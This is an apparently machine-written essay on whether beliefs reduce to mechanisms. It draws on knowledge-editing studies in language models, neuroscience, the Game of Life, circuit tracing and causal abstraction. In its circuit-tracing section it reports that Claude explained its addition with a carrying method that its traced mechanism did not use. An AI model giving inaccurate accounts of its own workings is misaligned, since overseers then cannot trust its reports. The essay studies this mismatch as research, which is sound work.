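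Belief would be like phlogiston if the states that control what people say turned out to be largely unrelated to those that control what they do. Suppose one system in Henry's brain determined where he said his keys were and another determined where he looked for them, and the two agreed only because both had usually learned from the same experience. No single state would then do what his belief was supposed to do. For belief to be like temperature, neuroscientists would need to find a measurable property that determines what someone believes, and derive the laws of folk psychology from it. Belief would be like the gene if they found states that do most of what beliefs do, but that take different physical forms and lack some feature that common sense attributes to beliefs.

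At present, the best guess seems to be that beliefs are most like genes. They predict too much of what people do to be much like phlogiston, and no neural property is a good candidate for the role that kinetic energy plays in explaining temperature.

The philosopher William Lycan went further and said that we could be wrong about most of what we think about beliefs and still be talking about beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues replied that by this standard phlogiston exists too, since we could say that it is oxygen and that chemists before Lavoisier were very wrong about it. So the question is which features a state can lack and still be a belief. Ramsey and colleagues thought that one feature was essential, and that some neural networks lack it.

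### A network that stored sixteen facts

The feature is that beliefs are separate from one another. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs can also take effect separately. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is no longer running. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is usually a fact about which one he used.

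Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence went in as sixteen binary digits. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, with the first half standing for dogs and the second for having fur. In a network of this kind, each hidden unit computes

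h = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆),

where the x's are the digits, the w's are that unit's weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit combines the four hidden values in the same way. Training adjusted the weights and constants until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also answered correctly that cats have legs and don't have scales, although neither sentence had been in its training.

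No part of Network A stores only "Dogs have fur". Many of the weights that help it judge that sentence also help it judge "Dogs have paws" and "Cats have fur". Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored fact rather than another caused a particular answer. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of those differences could be singled out as the extra belief. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find nothing the two had in common that could be described in terms of weights and units. They argued that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, but they took no position on whether it does.

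Ramsey and colleagues also rejected the idea that beliefs are the activation patterns of the four hidden units. Each sentence produces its own pattern, but the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. The network's *disposition* to produce a pattern does last, but they saw no way for one such disposition to be causally active while another was inactive. Frances Egan objected more generally, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, that a theory can fail to support common sense without showing it to be false. For example, quantum physics has no place for tables and chairs in its basic vocabulary, but this does not show that they don't exist.

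The task is also a problem. Network A judges one sentence at a time and never infers one from another, so it can't be in Clouseau's position. It may be impossible to say which stored fact it used because its task never requires such an inference.

Ramsey and colleagues took one other objection seriously, that a network's weights might hold facts separately in some way that isn't obvious. A computer can scatter a document across its memory so that nobody looking at the memory could locate a sentence, yet someone who knew the system could erase one sentence and leave the rest. They conceded that discovering something similar in networks would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect it.

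### Locating and editing facts in language models

Researchers have since looked for something of this kind in language models, which also spread what they learn across shared weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to its representation of the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which places brought the answer back. Some of the most effective were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

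They then edited single facts. In one part of such a layer, a matrix W takes a list of numbers k, which represents the subject, and turns it into another list, Wk, which carries information about the subject. To replace this information with v, a simplified version of their method changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying this by k gives W′k = v, so the model now retrieves the new information. If q represents some other subject and is at right angles to k, then kᵀq = 0, and W′q = Wq. The edit can therefore alter every number in the matrix without changing the information about that subject. Meng and colleagues' method also corrects for subjects whose representations aren't at right angles to k.

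This is fairly strong evidence against inferring that facts are inseparable because they share weights. But later studies found that the separation is incomplete and that the locations are less informative than they seemed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the places where restoring activations had the most effect were not reliably the best places to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model had stored the fact there. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that editing methods often failed to change related answers. If an edit changes who the model says someone's father is, for example, the model should also give different answers about that person's siblings.

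Edits also look less successful under realistic conditions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) reports that leading methods succeeded less than 40% of the time when models had to write their own answers. Earlier tests had reported rates above 95%, but they fed the model the correct answer word by word as it answered.

People often fail to draw consequences from what they believe, so such a failure doesn't prove that the belief was absent. Ramsey and colleagues themselves say that Henry could know that his keys are in the refrigerator and still go on searching the bedroom. But if a change affects only the answer to one form of question, we have little reason to call it a change of belief. We would want it to affect inferences and decisions too.

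Yavuz's two-step questions, such as the one about Simba and Scar, are closer to Clouseau's case because the models had to use one fact to reach another. But for many of these questions, no single set of neurons controlled the answer. Overall, the facts stored in language models seem more separable than Ramsey and colleagues expected and less separable than we ordinarily take beliefs to be. This is roughly what we would expect from the comparison with genes, provided that a stored fact can count as a belief, which depends on further criteria.

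### Memory and molecules

John Bickle thinks neuroscientists have already reduced some psychological phenomena to the level of cells and molecules, far below that of networks. In *Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2003), he defended what he called ruthless reductionism. Neuroscientists intervene on cells or molecules and track the effects on behaviour. When they succeed, he argued, psychological explanations are useful only for suggesting where to look next.

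His main example is memory consolidation, the process that turns a short-term memory into a lasting one. When a neuron receives strong, repeated signals, its level of a small molecule called cAMP rises. This releases an active form of an enzyme, PKA, some of which enters the nucleus and activates a protein called CREB. CREB switches on genes whose proteins strengthen the neuron's connections for the long term.

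In 1994, Roussoudan Bourtchuladze and colleagues put mice that lacked the main forms of CREB in a chamber and gave them a mild electric shock. When the mice were put back half an hour later, they froze in fear, as normal mice do. A day later, they froze much less than normal mice. This is impressive evidence, because changing one protein impaired long-term memory and largely spared short-term memory. The pathway also explains why a lasting memory takes time to form, which psychologists had discovered from behaviour but couldn't explain.

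However, other experimenters found in 1997 that mice with the same mutation could form normal long-term memories if they had longer rests between training sessions. To predict what such a mouse will remember, we need to know its training schedule as well as its molecules.

The pathway also leaves out what the memory is about. Very similar molecules are involved when a sea slug learns to withdraw its gill and when a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell, so the molecules can't explain why a mouse fears one chamber and not another. That depends on which neurons changed and what they are connected to. In 2012, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues labelled neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a chamber, and later used light to switch those neurons on in a different chamber. The mice froze, although nothing bad had ever happened to them there. This is a mechanistic explanation of a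 particular memory, but the important facts are about groups of cells rather than molecules, and the experimenters chose those cells by what the mouse was learning at the time.

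## Does knowing every part of a system explain its behaviour?

The experimenters who switched on a mouse's fear memory knew only a small part of what its brain was doing. A reductionist could argue that this is the only reason they needed psychological terms, and that neuroscientists who knew every part could do without them. People already know every part of an old computer chip and a simple mathematical game, and they come fairly close for one small worm.

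### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried out the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood. Atari's games console used a nearly identical version. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on this map runs the original games and shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of a single animal.

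Neuroscientists often study a brain area by finding out what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors, disabling them one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. At most 385 stopped only one or two. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of these transistors were dedicated to a single game, such as Donkey Kong.

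No transistor in a game console's chip is dedicated to a particular game. The transistors belong to small all-purpose circuits, such as the ones that add two digits, and a game fails without a given transistor if its opening instructions need that circuit. *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* run on the same chip and differ only in the program on the cartridge, so no list of transistors could explain what makes one game different from the other.

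Other methods also misled. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot on the screen, much as some neurons respond to brightness, but they had no direct role in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. The test correctly suggested that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the opposite direction.

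Jonas and Kording hoped to recover the cycle that computer science students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending two numbers to the adder. None of the methods came close to revealing this, even with perfect data. The experiment shows that a complete record of the parts doesn't by itself explain how they are organised. It doesn't favour psychological descriptions, because the missing account was itself mechanistic. Jonas and Kording also thought that better experiments would have helped, such as making the chip repeat a single arithmetical operation so that the effects of disabling transistors were easier to interpret.

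### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a map of their wiring in 1986, and biologists have since refined it. Yet Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, writes that biologists still have not fully described the circuits behind the worm's behaviour and do not know what many of its neurons do.

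Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the wiring predicts what the neurons do. In 113 worms, they used light to activate neurons in the head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 6% of them. They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram and compared the results. The simulation's R², a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect predictions, was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time.

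A wiring diagram can fail to predict how neurons respond partly because it doesn't always show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. When Randi and colleagues chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, the predictions improved but still matched the measurements poorly. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons outside the connections on the diagram. In mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better.

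These predictions were of neural activity in immobilised worms. Predicting behaviour also requires working out how neurons drive muscles and how muscles move the worm through soil or over a dish. Still, when Emmons sorted the worm's neurons into ten groups by their connections alone, the groups corresponded to broad categories of behaviour. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reports that some features of the wiring robustly predict how activity is organised, especially in the circuits for locomotion, but describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved. So biologists can use the wiring diagram to suggest which neurons help a worm back away from something, but they can't use it to predict reliably what a given worm will do next.

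The worm is weaker evidence against reductionism than the chip, though critics often cite it. The worm's wiring diagram leaves out much of the mechanism, so a reductionist can reasonably ask for the rest before giving up on a mechanistic explanation.

### Studying the behaviour first

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue that neuroscientists usually can't interpret a mechanism until they have analysed the behaviour it produces, and that experiments on neurons can show what causes a behaviour without explaining how the animal does it. They quote Marr's remark that trying to understand perception by studying neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying feathers. For example, a biologist who had only an ostrich feather to study probably wouldn't discover that flight exists.

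Their best example is the barn owl, which can locate a mouse in the dark by sound. A sound from the left reaches the owl's left ear slightly before its right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a brain to use this difference. Signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to a row of neurons, each of which fires only if both signals reach it together. If the sound arrives at the ears at times *t*ₗ and *t*ᵣ, and the paths to a neuron take times *d*ₗ and *d*ᵣ, that neuron fires when

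*t*ₗ + *d*ₗ = *t*ᵣ + *d*ᵣ.

If the sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the neuron that fires is the one whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer, so its position in the row indicates the direction of the mouse. Biologists later found this kind of arrangement in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised it just by recording from neurons and staining tissue. They add that gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and different circuitry, which makes this a better example of multiple realisation than most that philosophers invent.

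They also give an example of researchers skipping the behavioural step. Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey perform it. Some scientists concluded that these neurons enable the monkey to understand the other's intention. But they had no separate behavioural evidence that the monkey understood anything, so their psychological claim was only an interpretation of the recordings.

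Krakauer and colleagues want experimenters to study natural behaviour, but Froemke (2026) argues in *But What Behavior?* that adaptable species such as rodents and humans may have no definable natural behaviour. He would instead measure outcomes that matter for survival and reproduction. His proposal changes which behaviour researchers would analyse, but leaves the case for analysing behaviour largely intact.

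The owl example supports analysis at Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. Jeffress's proposal refers to delays and coincidences but not to what the owl believes or wants, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect the finished science to make no use of belief and desire.

### Gliders

Biologists do not know all of the worm's parts, and the researchers studying the chip lacked the right description of its parts. Dennett chose an example in which both the parts and the right description of them are known. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, takes place on a grid of square cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it will be on; otherwise it will be off. This rule is the whole physics of Life, and anyone who applies it can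 predict the next step perfectly.

One pattern of five cells, the glider, behaves like this (# marks a cell that is on):

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

After four steps the original shape is back, one square lower and one square to the right. The most natural description is that a glider has travelled across the grid, although no cell has moved, because cells can only switch on and off. This description also requires the least calculation. To predict where the glider will be after 400 steps, we can divide 400 by four, which puts it 100 squares down and 100 to the right. Applying the rule to every cell of a 200-by-200 grid would take 16 million updates to give the same answer.

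Dennett used this saving to define when a pattern is real. He imagined a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, that form five black squares with a few errors. Transmitting the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes fewer. Ten bits are enough to specify any one of the 900 positions, so nine stray dots add only about 90 bits. If a random half of the dots broke the rule, it would save nothing. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Gładziejewski (2025) writes in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that real patterns exist because of mathematical facts about how far data can be compressed.

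The description doesn't have to be perfect. In another of Dennett's examples, two people bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown has found some order in those errors and uses a more complicated pattern that makes fewer. Both make money. Brown can say that his pattern is better, but Jones can reply that his own takes less work and lets him place more bets. Dennett didn't think one of them had to be wrong.

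He then applied this to psychology. People have built clocks, wires and logic gates in Life, and Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation* describes all of these as just patterns of bits. In principle they could build a computer that plays chess. A self-reproducing version would cover about 10¹³ cells, and at one millimetre per cell the screen would be three kilometres wide. The dots would look nothing like chess, but someone who knew how to read them could predict the next move from the intentional stance, without tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction would carry the usual risks of that stance, as well as the risk that a stray glider might crash into the machine.

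Even someone who knew every cell and the only law governing them could find the psychological pattern in a program's play, as Dennett's Martians could. But two programs that made the same moves in different ways would have the same pattern, so finding it doesn't show whether a program represents threats to its king or looks up its moves in an enormous table.

### When there is no short cut

Conway knew the rule of Life completely, but he didn't know whether any finite pattern could grow forever, and he offered a prize for the answer. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, suggested looking for a "gun" that repeatedly shoots gliders, and a group at MIT led by Bill Gosper found one that year.

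Wolfram calls the underlying difficulty *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its result with much less work than going through every step. A glider in empty space is reducible, because dividing the number of steps by four gives the number of cells it has moved diagonally, but Life in general is not. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Since any program can run on a computer built in Life, no method can predict the eventual fate of every Life pattern.

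If a result is truly irreducible, no description yields it quickly, including a psychological one. Irreducibility is therefore not an argument for higher-level descriptions, although people sometimes treat it as one because the lower level is too slow to calculate. Higher-level descriptions work where a system is partly reducible, like the glider, or where a rough answer will do. For example, an opponent may be confident that the chess computer will save its queen without knowing which move it will use.

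### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers who have a language model's weights are in the position that Jonas and Kording were in with the chip. They can record everything and need to find the organisation in it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a method called circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. It has five steps:

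1. They train a second network to imitate the layers of Claude that process information at each token. Since features seldom correspond to single neurons, the imitation has 30 million features instead, with only a few active at once, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6.
2. For the prompt they want to explain, they add a correction wherever the imitation differs from Claude. They also copy Claude's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without trying to explain them.
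3. They calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the later features and the output, and discard the features that contribute little. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
4. They look at texts in which each remaining feature is active, give it a label, and group features that seem to do the same job.
5. They suppress or replace features in Claude itself and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

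"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that a language model given the prompt "36+59=" ran two calculations in parallel. In the approximate one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which was exact but covered only the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

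The researchers then asked Claude how it got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but when the researchers traced the longer conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that Claude developed the two parallel calculations through training on sums, and separately learned to explain addition from people's explanations.

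The mismatch is good evidence that a model's account of its own method doesn't necessarily describe its mechanism, but it doesn't count against every psychological description. For example, Claude can know what 36 and 59 add up to whether or not it carries the 1.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in unexpected places. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation lasting 38 or 39 minutes had begun at minute 6 and so should end at minute 45. The feature was also active in academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, a year that Claude could get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

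Krakauer and colleagues would probably not have found this by starting from behaviour, since it is hard to see why anyone would test whether a model adds up journal volumes. But the researchers identified the feature by plotting its activity over 10,000 sums, from 0+0 to 99+99. They could interpret the mechanism because they had a carefully designed task whose correct answers they already knew, much as Krakauer and colleagues recommend.

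Other models may add differently, or the same process may look different when studied with other tools. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating this helix, much like the clock method once attributed to small networks that do modular addition.

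### How far the method reaches

Lindsey and colleagues say that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure rests on their own judgement, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they say, the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The corrections in step 2 have no interpretation, and the attention patterns remain unexplained. A practised researcher can often spot the main steps in ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, but testing that picture may take longer, and the result explains only one response to one prompt. The figure of a quarter comes from applying a 2025 tool to a 2024 model, and developers have since released much more capable models.

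Much more complete explanations exist for much smaller networks. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add whole numbers and say they verified its entire algorithm and circuit, including the rare cases, with no known failures. They could do this partly because they built the model around a mathematical framework they had specified in advance, whereas Claude's developers didn't choose how it would add.

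Finding a circuit also gets harder quickly as networks grow, because a network with *n* components has 2ⁿ subsets, any of which might be the circuit. With 20 components there are about a million subsets, and a computer can test them all, as Méloux and colleagues did with their tiny networks. With 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so researchers have to use shortcuts, such as discarding weak connections, and these may miss a better circuit.

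### The case against looking for circuits

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is a mistaken approach. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a kilobyte, is probably too short to describe an advanced model accurately, since the model's weights fill terabytes. If so short an explanation were accurate, they suggest, developers could have built a far simpler model. They add that an explanation that leaves out unusual cases would miss the ones in which models are most likely to do something dangerous.

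The argument works against a short explanation of everything a model does, but less well against a short explanation of one ability, just as a description of a glider can be accurate without describing the whole grid. It also applies to psychological descriptions, which are even shorter. "The model wants to be helpful" is only a few dozen bytes long and doesn't cover unusual cases. A researcher with a mechanistic account can at least add detail when that account fails.

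Their evidence from the field's history is harder to answer. One popular technique highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but the highlights barely changed when researchers scrambled some of the network's layers. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different ones in another collection of text. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, used for one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

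A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. It is closely related to the imitation network used in circuit tracing. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving work on sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. This is a serious problem for replacing psychological descriptions in practice, because people have little reason to use a mechanistic account that predicts less well than a simpler method.

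Laboratories drew different conclusions. A month after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so the comparison supports studying models at a higher level.

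Lindsey and colleagues made a case for starting from the parts two months before Hendrycks and Hiscott published their argument. They accept that simpler tools such as probes may be enough to test a hypothesis about a model, but they think the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis, and that this will get harder as models do more complicated things. They had not predicted many of the mechanisms they found. They also expect better methods to replace their own, and they warn that finding nothing dangerous in a model with the present method would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

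That seems a fair defence of circuit tracing as a way of making discoveries, but it does not show that circuits are the best basis for predicting or controlling a model. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to do that with representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this method look for patterns spread over many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than the overall pattern. But a researcher who labels a pattern "honesty" needs separate evidence for the label, as with the mirror neurons.

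## How can a higher-level description be tested against a mechanism?

A researcher who labels a pattern of activations "honesty" or "the sum so far" is claiming that the network uses the pattern in a certain way. The most exact method available for testing such claims is *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple account of causes and effects is true of a more detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as finding intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network's known but opaque details.

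The test compares two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables and rules for how each variable's value depends on the others. The low-level model is the network, with a variable for every activation. The high-level model is the hypothesis, and it may have only a few variables. The researcher also needs a map from activations to values of the high-level variables.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example of such a map. One step in their high-level model checks whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are the same. In the network, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. The map translates a pair of equal activations as "same" and any other pair as "different". So (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different", and the map discards which input was larger.

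The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. In symbols,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the high-level model, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the high-level model, and τ is the map. This can hold only if the details that the map discards make no difference to the high-level result, which is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance. It does not settle where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore usually also require each high-level variable to have its own separate set of low-level ones.

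### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, and the hypothesis is that one site inside it, meaning some group of neurons, carries X + Y. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this example to explain a test called an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and record the activations at the site.
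3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the site's activations with the recorded ones.

If the site carries X + Y, it now holds 4 + 5 = 9. The network still adds the base input's Z, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the site carried Y + Z, it would hold 5 + 7 = 12, and the output would be 1 + 12 = 13. If the network did not use the site, the output would still be 6, even if a probe could read X + Y there perfectly.

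The choice of source input matters. The original paper used (4, 5, 6), which can't separate these hypotheses, and even (4, 5, 7) leaves two of them tied:

| The site carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| X + Z | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that interpretability research on large networks can in practice aim only at approximate abstraction.

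In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers. They had first trained it to add numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. The swaps showed that the network stored X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, and that only the full sum remained by layer 11. In between, X + Y was a more accurate description than Y + Z or X + Z, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't use Z while it is processing Y. But none of the three was fully accurate, so "it adds the first two numbers and then the third" is only partly true of this network.

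One hypothesis, that a single variable holds the whole sum, did score perfectly at every layer. But it is almost trivial, because if we swap in enough activations to carry everything that matters about the source input, the network will output the source's sum. High accuracy is strong evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis could easily have failed the test.

Pîslar and her co-authors responded by letting the high-level model vary with the input. It might describe the network as computing X + Y first for some inputs, and leave the intermediate steps unspecified for others. The researcher then has to choose between explaining more inputs and explaining fewer more accurately. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also uses failures to refine the hypothesis, by grouping inputs according to whether their activations can be substituted for one another.

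*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applied the test outside arithmetic, to two networks that judged the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". One, based on the language model BERT, got 88% right, and an older design got 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed a method from logic that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The weaker network showed no sign of this structure.

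### Swapping directions instead of neurons

Since features seldom correspond to single neurons, researchers often swap a direction in the activations. If u is a direction of length 1, and h_b and h_s are the lists of activations at the site for the base and source inputs, the new activations are

h′ = h_b + (u·h_s − u·h_b)u.

Here u·h measures how far h extends along u. The formula replaces the base activations' value along u with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. In *distributed alignment search*, a computer adjusts the direction, or several directions at once, until the swaps match the high-level model as often as possible. The researcher then tests the result on new swaps.

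Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate why this matters with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation, which can be either "same" or "different". The obvious algorithm compares the members of each pair and then compares the two results. Neural networks have learned to do this task in a general way, which some psychologists had doubted was possible. When researchers looked for the algorithm in such a network, they couldn't match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. They found it once they allowed rotations, which amounts to looking for directions.

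Geiger and colleagues claim that this explains what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, which is an old question in the philosophy of mind. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a translation such as a rotation. Then computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, in Woodward's interventionist sense.

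They also think it helps to explain how a part inside a system comes to represent something. They adopt three conditions: the part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. Swaps are good evidence for the first two conditions, but the third is harder to test.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

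Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that some definitions of "implementing a computation" are trivial, because if a system's states only have to match a program's states in sequence, almost anything implements almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the program's parts must also correspond to parts of the system with the right causal relations between them. Causal abstraction is a stricter version of this requirement.

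The problem returns if the map can be as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with such maps and under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and for each output, every layer must have some setting that can produce it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

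Roughly, this works because a complicated enough map can identify each input from its activations, provided that each input produces a distinct pattern. The map can then compute X + Y from that input and, after a swap, select whatever activations make the network output the predicted answer. Every intervention therefore gives the predicted result, even though the addition happens in the map and not in the network.

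The experiments show that this happens in practice. On the same-or-different task, linear maps (in effect, rotations) recovered the algorithm's variables poorly in the last layer of a small network, which would normally suggest that the network had stopped using the variables in that form. Flexible non-linear maps recovered them almost perfectly in every layer. They even reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

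Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names recur. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

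Geiger and colleagues reply that Sutter's group found such maps strikingly difficult to learn. That is true of only one of the algorithms, which copies the first input to an intermediate variable. Its accuracy stayed near 50% whatever map the researchers used. Practical difficulty is therefore not much protection against triviality.

### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which is reasonable because later parts of a network can easily use information stored along a direction. In the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability during training, whereas a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. But linear maps would miss any variables that networks store in other ways. For example, researchers have trained small networks that store a sequence using the size of a pattern as well as its direction.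 According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model.

A researcher could instead prefer the simplest map that achieves a given accuracy. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough later in training, as we would expect if training builds the algorithm into the network. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who used probes argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

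Testing the map on new kinds of input seems the best of the proposed remedies. When Sutter's group trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some way that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right. Testing on unseen inputs of the same kind isn't enough, because the misleading maps passed that test.

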